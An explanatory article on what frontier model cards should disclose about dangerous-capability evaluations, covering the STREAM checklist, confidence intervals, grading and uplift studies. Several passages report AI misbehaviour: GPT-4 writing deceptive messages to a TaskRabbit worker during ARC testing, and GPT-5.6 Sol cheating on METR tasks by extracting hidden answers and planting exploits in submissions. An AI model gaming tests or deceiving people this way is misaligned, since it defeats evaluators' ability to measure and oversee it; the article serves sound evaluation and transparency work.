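# Model cards for frontier models and what they should disclose about dangerous-capability evaluations

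## What is a frontier model card, and what are dangerous-capability evaluations?

A frontier model card is a public document in which an AI developer describes one of its most capable models, the tests it ran, and its reasons for releasing the model. Developers also call it a system card, model report or safety report, and the differences seldom matter. Much of a card covers ordinary performance. The part that bears on public safety reports the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human guidance.

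### From a two-page sheet to a case for release

The model card began as a tool for fairness. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a record of one to two pages. Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. These faults were found only after the systems were in use. The proposed card had nine headings, including intended use, metrics, evaluation data and caveats. The most important part was a set of results for each group of people and for combinations of groups, such as age with race, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some of them. The card also listed out-of-scope uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. The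 two sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that flags toxic comments.

The template was intended for people who were choosing whether to use a model, writing rules for its use, or affected by its output. It was not meant to address whether the model should be released. Many cards fell short even of this modest aim. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating such documentation automatically, cites a 2024 analysis of a large number of cards in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. The template was also inadequate for later purposes. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Developers of large language models have built their own structures for these.

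OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published an early example, the *GPT-4 System Card*, in March 2023. It cites the earlier model cards as an inspiration, but it is about 60 pages long and covers the whole system around the model, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, which had minimal safety measures, with the version it launched. It recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe for harmful behaviour and arranged for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The conclusion was that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of this.

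No developer had yet published a rule for what result would stop a launch. Over the following years, companies adopted safety frameworks, which are published policies that name levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, dates the first framework to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework.

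Once a developer had a framework, its model card could document how it applied the framework's rules. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came with a scorecard that ran from low to critical, and OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. Under a later version of the framework, quoted by METR, OpenAI may release a model with "High" capability once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Developers can also publish cards for models they withhold from general release. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it was withholding the model because of a large increase in its capabilities, and would instead give a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work.

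The readers of model cards have changed along with the cards' purpose. A company considering a smile detector could test it on its own photographs. Regulators, rival developers' safety teams and members of the public can rarely repeat a biological-weapons test. Members of the public may never use a frontier model, but they share the risk if it helps an attacker. All these readers rely on the card for much of their evidence, so its omissions matter more than they did in a two-page sheet.

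The case for giving outsiders such evidence goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The paper distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. It recommends that developers consider ways of reporting results outside the company. One suggestion, close to the modern model card, is that before deployment a developer would share its test results and its reasons for thinking the deployment safe. The paper leaves open whether the recipients should be auditors, researchers, regulators or the public. It warns that published results might, for instance, spur investment in weapons programmes or show a competitor that it had fallen behind, and that people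 might trust the evaluations too much.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help an untrained person with the laboratory work that a biological attack requires. It recruits forty people without laboratory experience and asks them all to carry out the same harmless procedure, which requires similar skills. Twenty may use only the internet, and the other twenty may also use the model. If five people in the first group and twelve in the second succeed, the success rate is 25 per cent without the model and 60 per cent with it.

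The numbers are invented, but the design is used in real uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such trials on a simulated sequence of steps from an attack. Even a clear result needs interpretation, because the volunteers did not have to obtain a pathogen or avoid the police, and with twenty people in each group, some of the difference may be due to chance.

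Uplift studies are slow and need many people, so developers also use less demanding methods. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that yields a score comparable across models. LAB-Bench, which the Forum listed in April 2025, covers practical biology research. Benchmarks run quickly but give limited insight into what a model could do in a real attack. In an agentic task, the model receives tools and a goal that it must reach over many steps. ARC's test of GPT-4 was of this type. Shevlane and colleagues report that ARC had the model write deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. In expert red-teaming, specialists attack the model as an adversary would, looking for the worst it can produce. The findings depend on who the specialists are. OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4 testers mostly had ties to English-speaking, Western countries and that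 its recruiting probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already considering.

The Forum sets out a sequence of steps that a developer can follow. The developer first compares the new model with one already judged safe enough to release. If the new model is more capable, the developer tests it for a particular skill that experts think attackers need but lack. If the model supplies that skill, the developer then simulates a longer stretch of the attack. The sequence is sensible, but the first step needs tests on which better models still get better scores. It can't rely on a saturated test, on which models score so near the top that the test no longer tells them apart or rules anything out. This is now a practical problem. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based evaluations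 "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Of the threats developers test for, METR found three to be most common across the twelve frameworks: biological weapons (often together with chemical ones), cyberattacks and automated AI research. Anthropic includes automated AI research because AI systems able to do it could speed up progress so much that every other threat would develop very quickly. A fourth domain, loss of control, covers the possibility that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot readily stop it. Frameworks treat this domain less uniformly. Some cover a model's ability to copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running, and some cover deception of its developers.

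These lists change. METR's comparison used an older Anthropic policy that included cyber operations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, has thresholds for known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Model cards can also report tests for dangers that have no threshold. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a suite of cyber evaluations and called the models' overall cyber capabilities the strongest of any it had released.

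### From threat model to release decision

A dangerous-capability result means little on its own. It is one step in a chain of reasoning, and a complete model card lets readers follow every step. The table shows these steps for the invented study, using the threshold, safeguards and decision-makers from Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A description of who might cause harm, by what route, and which capability of the model would help them | A small group with undergraduate science training follows a known route to a biological weapon but lacks laboratory skill |
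| Test | An evaluation that measures the capability in question | Novices attempt a harmless procedure, with and without the model |
| Score | The result, set beside a comparison | 60 per cent succeed with the model, 25 per cent without |
| Capability threshold | The level at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons |
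| Safeguards | Measures that stop misuse of a capable model | Classifiers that block dangerous requests, with exemptions only for trusted users |
| Decision | Release, restricted release or no release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination |

The hardest step is deciding whether a score shows that a model has passed a threshold. The policy gives no rule for converting a score of 60 per cent into a judgement such as "significantly help". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. The developer therefore has to argue each case, and outsiders can test the argument only if they know how the developer obtained the score.

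Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A low score may reflect poor elicitation rather than a weak model. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step markedly improved its performance. In an October 2024 entry in its public policy log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating capabilities was low.

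Refusals distort scores in a similar way. If a model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, its score may greatly understate the help available to a user who gets around the refusal. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. OpenAI used the early version of GPT-4 in its card for a related purpose, to show the risks with minimal safety measures in place.

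A score also needs a baseline, which is the result of a comparison group, such as human experts, novices or an earlier model. In the invented study, the baseline is the result of the group with internet access only. The choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. The same model might seem to add very little if it were compared with last year's chatbots.

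If a helpful-only model scores far below the relevant baseline even under strong elicitation, the developer may have a rule-out result, a score low enough to be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability of concern. A high score is weaker evidence that the model has the capability, because a model can do well on a test and still fail at the real task. Rule-out results are the most comfortable basis for a release, but they are becoming harder to get. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

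### Which documents describe one model

Because its assessments had become so subjective, Anthropic promised to write a separate safety report on sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The resulting *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is a claim-by-claim argument about whether the model might act against the people using it. In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar document on Claude Mythos Preview alongside that model's card.

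A periodic risk report covers more than a model card does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, introduced a risk report that appears every three to six months. Under the current version of the policy, the report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in earlier reports. For each threat model, Anthropic has to set out its evidence on capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February is therefore organized by threat model rather than by product. A risk report can also tell outsiders about internal models that no released product's card would cover. The August edition, which ran to 186 pages, included one that Anthropic had no plans to release, according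 to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The fourth document comes from an external evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's tests. Anthropic piloted outside review in 2025, when it published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 together with a review by METR (Anthropic, 2025). Its policy now includes outside review but requires a full one only in limited circumstances. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines one part of the February Risk Report. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but it thought the overall argument overlooked the chance of AI research accelerating substantially before it is fully automated. It also limited its conclusions to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, excluding Mythos Preview.

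Someone who wants the full picture of one model may have to read all of these documents, which have different dates. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low" and referred readers to the August Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote in that report that its own arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. The rating alone does not convey this material qualification. The August report's coverage date was 15 July, nine days before the card for Claude Opus 5 appeared.

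These documents raise three questions for their writers and readers. The first is how much a developer must report about a test, and about the model it tested, before an outsider can judge the result. The reporting standard STREAM is one attempt at an answer. The second is how the developer should explain a result so that readers neither overestimate nor underestimate what it shows. The third is when carry-over holds, meaning when a developer may apply a safety conclusion about one version to another without repeating the full assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies in part on carry-over. Anthropic had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low, and it supported its assessment of Opus 5 by stating that the new model was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Fable 5 was therefore the reference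 model, the fully assessed model against which a developer compares a later version.

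## What must a card say about a single evaluation?

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist of what a model card should report about each test for chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the first version in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025, because developers were basing important safety claims on test results while leaving out basic facts about the tests. A reader might learn that a model scored 62.5 per cent on a biology test without learning how many questions there were, who marked the answers or how well a person would have done.

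The checklist has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the card must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model behind the test, a sample question, and any scores that would be strong evidence for or against a capability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what marked the answers |
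| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, its safeguards, and the methods used to bring out its abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, and how staff reached it |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and for automated grading, so fewer than 28 apply to a typical test. For example, 19 apply to a multiple-choice test without a human baseline, and 23 to an open-ended test with human graders and a human baseline.

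### The design of STREAM

The STREAM team started from a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its members, had written for analysing reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Three members expanded it separately, merged their drafts and revised the result after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the team clarified the wording based on their comments. Consulting the companies helped keep the checklist practical. Most of it covers facts that a developer already has after running a careful test, and many criteria take only a few sentences to answer. But STREAM therefore puts little pressure on developers to run better tests.

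Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A card earns 1 point if it meets the minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. For the length of a test, the minimum is to state how many questions the model attempted. If the developer used only part of a longer test, a card must also state the original length and how the subset was chosen to earn the full point. Having only three grades limits disagreement between graders, and the half point rewards an honest but incomplete effort.

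The total is easy to misread. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so a card with 90 per cent of the points is still insufficient. The points also carry equal weight, so a card loses as much for omitting its graders' qualifications as for omitting the model version tested, although the second omission could make the whole result useless.

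Only information in the card itself counts. If a benchmark's designers published human scores in their own paper and the developer leaves them out of its card, the card gets no credit for a baseline. McCaslin and colleagues wanted readers to have all the evidence in one place. The rule makes cards longer and more repetitive. It also doesn't fit well with the newer practice of describing one model in a card, a risk report and an outside review. A developer could publish everything on the checklist and still score badly because half of it was in the risk report.

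The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks because benchmarks were common in model cards, security experts had studied chemical and biological weapons closely, and there was more agreement on capability thresholds than in many other domains. The team also lacked the time to cover more, but expected that extending the criteria to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) still described version 1 as current, and no second version or extension to another domain seems to have followed by October 2026. This gap matters more now that developers also rely on agentic tasks, cyber tests and uplift studies, for which the criteria are incomplete.

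Finally, STREAM measures how well a card reports a test, not how good the test is or how safe the model is. It is meant to give outsiders enough information to judge those things themselves. A card can therefore get full marks for candidly describing a worthless test, as long as an expert could tell from the description that the test was worthless. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

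### What the test measures

Under STREAM, a card must link each test to a threat model by naming the type of attacker, the type of weapon and the capability that would help. For full credit, it must also explain why the test is a good measure of that capability and where it falls short. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with sample text from an imaginary developer. One sample concerns novices much like those in the previous section's table, with about $15,000 to spend. The matching test gives the model a short description of a virology experiment and asks it what went wrong. The developer acknowledges that the questions don't specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons.

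Without this explanation, a reader could easily apply a score to the wrong danger. A model that scores low on questions about designing new toxins may still help a novice follow a known recipe, and a high score on textbook questions does not prove that the model can guide someone through delicate laboratory work.

A sample question and answer let readers see how hard the test is. The developer may black out dangerous details if enough remains to show the complexity of the task. For full credit, it must also state whether the sample is typical. In one sample text, the question is at the 54th percentile of difficulty. If a developer printed its hardest question without saying so, readers would overestimate the test's difficulty and be too alarmed by a high score. An unusually easy question would have the opposite effect.

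Government evaluators have reached similar views. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated testing, advises evaluators to inspect a benchmark's questions by hand where possible. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which nine countries and the European Union develop shared methods. Outsiders cannot inspect the questions in a secret test, so the sample in the card may be all they can see of it.

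A score can also be distorted when developers shorten a long test, as they sometimes do to save time. If they keep the hardest questions, a model that would have done well on the full test may score low and seem to lack the ability. But a shorter test may be better than the full one if it keeps the questions most relevant to the threat. Readers can't tell which happened unless the card gives the test's original length and explains how the developers chose the questions.

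The answer format matters just as much, because it affects what a score means. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 62.5 per cent on average. A reader who did not know the format could think the model knew more than 60 per cent of the material. Multiple-choice questions can also contain accidental clues to the right answer. However, some designers have found multiple-choice tests harder than open-ended ones when questions have several correct options and the model must find them all.

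Developers may change the format of a well-known benchmark. For its o3 model in 2025, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, but a reader who compared the result with scores on the original version would have underrated the model. STREAM therefore requires developers to disclose and justify any departure from a benchmark designer's method.

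### Who marks the answers

A score is accurate only if the answer key is right. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which models' scores on several biology benchmarks stopped rising well below 100 per cent, which suggests that some of the official answers were wrong. A reader who did not know this might conclude that the models lacked the remaining knowledge. Overly rigid marking can also make models look less capable than they are, for instance by rejecting a correct answer given in different units. The card must therefore identify who wrote the key or marking scheme and describe any checks. In the sample text, two microbiologists with doctorates write the scheme, two others check it independently, and the team discards five questions on which they disagree.

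Open-ended answers need a marker as well as an answer key. For human markers, STREAM requires a card to give their number, qualifications and employer, how the developer recruited them, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and some indication of how far they agreed. In the sample text, three markers grade each answer without knowing its source. They disagree on 23 per cent of the questions, which they then discuss, and they exclude the 7 per cent of responses on which they still cannot agree. A percentage alone would omit these details, and readers might mistake a contested judgement by a few people for a measurement.

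Developers increasingly use another AI model to mark answers, which is faster and cheaper. When they do, the card must name that model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. The choice of model matters because, according to research that McCaslin and colleagues cite, automated graders can recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously. NAAIMES calls for a check against human judgement on a representative sample of answers. It also warns that evaluators who automate marking may be tempted to test whatever a machine can easily mark instead of what they wanted to know.

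STREAM's sample text reports such a check on 192 of 1,920 responses, with a correlation of about 0.8 between the automated grader and three experts. The correlation shows that the grader ranks answers much as the experts do, but not that it gives them similar marks. A grader that deducted the same amount from every answer would rank them just as well, yet it could push a model's score below a fixed rule-out line. A card should therefore also report the average mark from the grader and from the experts.

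### Averages, intervals and repeated runs

Suppose a model answers 30 of 48 questions correctly, or 62.5 per cent, and the developer has declared that any score below 60 per cent rules out the capability being tested. The score is invented, but the test length and the 60 per cent threshold come from STREAM's sample texts. On its face, the score is slightly too high to rule out the capability.

The 48 questions are a sample of those the developer could have asked about this skill, and a different 48 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures this variation. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.625 × 0.375/48), or about 7 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from about 49 to 76 per cent. If evaluators repeated the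 evaluation many times with fresh questions, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

The 60 per cent line is well inside this interval, so the score does not show whether the model's true rate is above or below it. The true rate could be 52 per cent, which would be reassuring, but it could also be 74 per cent. A score of 58 per cent would have been just as inconclusive, despite being below the line. The whole interval would lie below 60 per cent only if the model answered 22 or fewer of the 48 questions correctly, a score of at most 46 per cent.

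A longer test narrows the interval. The table shows the result if the model keeps answering 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly.

| Questions | Correct answers | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 30 | 49 to 76 per cent |
| 192 | 120 | 56 to 69 per cent |
| 480 | 300 | 58 to 67 per cent |
| 1,920 | 1,200 | 60.3 to 64.7 per cent |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many questions. If the model's true rate is this close to the threshold, the developer would need more than 1,400 questions to show that the model is above it. Few specialist biology tests can be that long, because experts have to write and check every question. When a short test gives a score near the threshold, the card should say that the test did not settle whether the model is above it.

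Putting the same 48 questions to the model ten times does not produce 480 independent answers. Treating them as independent in the formula would give an interval of 58 to 67 per cent, which is too narrow. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on 99 recent programming exercises. Sixteen models attempted each exercise five times under each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in all. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80 per cent of the exercises. When a model always gets a question right, asking it again gives no information about how it would do on a new question.

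In their analysis, the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) has two parts:

variance = (σ² + μ/R) / N

N is the number of questions and R is the number of runs per question. σ² is the variation in difficulty between questions, and μ is the chance variation between a model's attempts at the same question. More runs shrink only the part that contains μ, while more questions shrink both parts. An unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the interval by 14 per cent for the median model and by at most 23 per cent for any model.

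If the median proportion held in the invented case, unlimited runs of the 48 questions would narrow the interval from 49–76 per cent to about 51–74 per cent. A single run of 192 questions would narrow it much further, to 56–69 per cent. The gain from repetition will vary from test to test. Zhou and colleagues used only one, fairly low, randomness setting for the models' answers, and they note that repetition would help more on a test with many questions of middling difficulty. But more runs cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

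A card should therefore say what its interval refers to. To predict how the model would do on the same 48 questions tomorrow, readers need only the variation between runs. An attacker will ask other questions, so a judgement about danger needs the wider interval. The same confusion is common elsewhere. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a guide to statistical models for benchmark results. NIST's announcement of the guide, *New Report*, warns that common methods of analysis can mix up different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. In trials on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, NIST used these statistical models to separate the sources of variation in a score and to estimate each question's difficulty.

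STREAM is weak on statistical uncertainty. For full credit, a card must report the number of runs and an interval or another measure of uncertainty, but the developer can choose the measure. In STREAM's sample text, a model scores 47.3 per cent over ten runs, with an interval of 42.1 to 52.5 per cent. The width of that interval matches the variation between runs. If each of the 48 questions was marked right or wrong, the uncertainty about the model's score on new questions could be as much as 14 points on either side, instead of 5. A developer that followed the sample could therefore give readers too much confidence in its result.

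Repeated runs have other uses. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three are enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from chance. Repetition also shows a model's best performance, which matters because one dangerous answer may be all an attacker needs. In the STREAM sample, the average is 47.3 per cent, but the best run reaches 68.8 per cent, above the 60 per cent line. Readers might miss an ability the model shows occasionally if they saw only the average, or think the model reliable if they saw only the maximum. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of attempts, so it means little unless the card gives that number.

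The last criterion on performance concerns tests under different conditions. In the sample, the average rises from 47.3 to 52.6 per cent when the testers add scaffolding, which is software that helps the model organise its work. It reaches 63.7 per cent when they also allow longer answers and keep the best of five. If a developer reported only the first figure, readers would think the model scored well below 60 per cent. A developer that tried no other conditions must say so and, for full credit, explain why.

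### What the score is compared with

A score of 62.5 per cent could be typical of undergraduates or better than most specialists. STREAM prefers human baselines as a way to interpret such scores, and the card must describe the people tested as carefully as the model. "Expert" is vague, since a chemist with a doctorate may know little about growing viruses. If such people set the baseline, a model could appear to have surpassed the experts without coming close to those in the relevant field.

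STREAM's sample baseline comes from 15 people with doctorates in relevant fields and an average of 12 years' experience. They score 62 per cent on average, with an interval of about 52 to 72 per cent. Without the interval, readers might conclude that a model scoring 65 per cent was better than the experts, which the data could not support. The average also hides that microbiologists score 71 per cent on questions about modifying pathogens but only 58 per cent on delivery mechanisms. Including scores from outside people's own fields in the average understates what a specialist can do and makes the model look more capable by comparison.

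The conditions matter for the same reason. The sample group has eight hours, internet access without AI tools, and pay of $200 an hour with bonuses for high scores. Tired or badly paid volunteers would probably have done worse, and readers would have overestimated the danger from the model. Test designers work hard to get a model's best performance, and a fair comparison requires similar effort with the people.

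Some developers will have good reasons to omit a human baseline. Export controls might make it hard to recruit experts for a test of sensitive knowledge, or earlier models may have so far surpassed human experts that another human score would add nothing. The card must then give the reason and offer another comparison. One option is to ask specialists what score would worry them, preferably through a Delphi process, in which a panel gives its views over several rounds. In the sample, eight biosecurity experts agree that a score above 65 per cent would be highly concerning.

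A developer whose model is well behind the leaders can compare it with a stronger model already in use. This takes little effort, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each new model is only slightly better than the last, every card can truthfully report a small increase while the ability grows from harmless to dangerous. A comparison with earlier models can't show how dangerous those models already were, so it is a poor substitute for a fixed standard.

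### How a scoring rule can decide the result

STREAM requires developers to disclose any detail of scoring that could meaningfully affect a result. METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the effect can be large. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that an AI agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is different from how long the model can keep working.

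GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which made the evaluation difficult. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

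| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts by the same model, and any one of them alone would have misled readers. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only the highest figure would think GPT-5.6 Sol could do nearly seven weeks of human work.

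Counting cheating as failure gives no credit for work the model did not do, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success implies an ability the model never showed. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the interval became too wide to use. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it based its judgment that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals in software and research on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

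### What agentic tasks and uplift studies need

STREAM partly covers agentic tests. Under STREAM, a card should state the number of subtasks, what counted as success and how the evaluator checked it, and it should describe the scaffolding, the tools and the model's environment. METR's experience suggests that the card should also define cheating, say how the evaluators looked for it and how often they found it, and give the result under each reasonable scoring rule. It should also include the instructions to the model, because METR believes that their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

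Evaluators should also read records of the model's attempts and report how many failures were unrelated to its ability. A broken tool or a badly configured network can stop a capable agent at the first step, and readers would then mistake a fault in the test for a weakness of the model. Official guidance is still scattered. NAAIMES lists the reliability of agents, the design of scaffolding and the configuration of the test environment as further difficulties, but it leaves agentic tests outside the scope of its guide. It refers readers to several other documents, including a draft that NIST introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Public comments on that draft closed on 31 March 2026.

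Uplift studies raise different problems because their subjects are people. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed researchers who had run such studies and set out provisional advice in an appendix, but they do not claim that STREAM's criteria are sufficient for uplift studies. Until a dedicated standard exists, they suggest borrowing from medicine and the social sciences. Examples include CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials, and public registries, where researchers can record their plans before they see results.

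A card should first explain how researchers chose the task and how closely it resembles the threat. Participants usually carry out a harmless procedure, which may be easier or harder than the dangerous equivalent. A study that lasts a few days is weak evidence of what a determined novice could learn in months. Researchers must also choose between following a whole attack in outline and examining one step closely. Several interviewees doubted the value of exercises in which people only write a plan. If a card states only that the model gave "no significant uplift", readers may apply the conclusion to parts of an attack that nobody studied.

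The card should describe the participants in as much detail as the task. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they must decide which characteristics of an attacker matter and find people who share them. If a company uses its own employees, they may have more technical skill than the attackers it has in mind. The card should define "novice" and report the participants' education, experience in biology and familiarity with AI tools.

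The last point matters because people often use a model badly. Some don't realise that they can send it photographs of a failed experiment, and others rely on it so heavily that they forget to search the internet. If participants had no training, a small effect may show only that they didn't know how to use the model. Training only the group with the model creates another problem, because the lessons may also teach some biology. Giving both groups the same training avoids much of that problem. The card should also state whether the model's safeguards were active.

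Keeping a comparison group from using AI is hard. Search engines now include AI-generated answers, and members of the group without the model can open a chatbot at home. Participants may also share tips, or one person may contaminate equipment that others use. Even minor problems like these can change the result of a study as small as the invented one in the previous section, which had 20 people in each group. The 95 per cent interval for its difference of 35 percentage points runs from about 6 to 64 points, so the study shows some uplift but gives only a rough idea of its size.

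Now suppose that two more people in the comparison group succeeded because they secretly used a chatbot. The difference falls to 25 points, with an interval from about −5 to 55. Because the interval now includes zero, a careless reader might conclude that the model gives no help. A card should therefore report the group sizes, the smallest effect the study could reliably have detected, the precautions against such breaches, and any breaches discovered.

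### EvalCards, a shorter alternative

EvalCards, which Dhar and colleagues first posted in November 2025, has a broader purpose and gives much less detail about each test. They reviewed 68 papers on how evaluations are reported and grouped the problems under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. Their card briefly summarizes a model's results in all areas. It lists the input types and languages tested, and gives each benchmark one row with its metric, score and prompting method. Separate sections cover safety tests and assessments by outsiders.

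Even this modest form was hard to fill in for three models released in 2024 and 2025. The developer of OLMo 2, an open model, published its safety results as a single average over six sets of questions, so readers could not tell how the model did on any particular risk. Google's launch post for Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned an internal safety review but gave no concrete findings.

EvalCards would make such gaps easy to see, but its rows have no place for the number of questions, the uncertainty or a baseline, so it can't support a judgement about dangerous capabilities. A score of 62.5 per cent would appear without any sign that the true figure might be 50 or 75. Dhar and colleagues describe their format as preliminary and have yet to test whether it helps readers. Their most useful addition, which has no counterpart in STREAM's 28 criteria, is that developers should name a team to handle challenges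 to published results, publish deadlines for its replies and correct the card when a challenge succeeds.

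## What must a card say about the model that was tested?

Claude Mythos 5 turned known crashes in a stripped-down version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4 per cent), according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but its classifiers detect cyber requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.8 per cent on this test. Someone who set Fable 5 the same task would therefore probably get a result close to Opus 4.8's.

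A score applies to the configuration that was tested, not to every version of the model with the same name. One part of the configuration is the checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point in training. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that some checkpoints did better on tests about weapons and others on tests of cyber skills or autonomy. Anthropic considered the scores of all of them in its assessment, and many of the published results come from whichever checkpoint scored highest. This is cautious, but together the results may overstate what any single checkpoint could do. Other parts of the configuration also affect scores. Refusal training and classifiers hide some of what a checkpoint can do, while tools and a larger computing budget bring out more of it.

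The number of attempts matters too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated attack on an industrial control system. In outside results included in Anthropic's June card, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. If the true success rate is 30 per cent, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34 per cent chance of seeing no success, and might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

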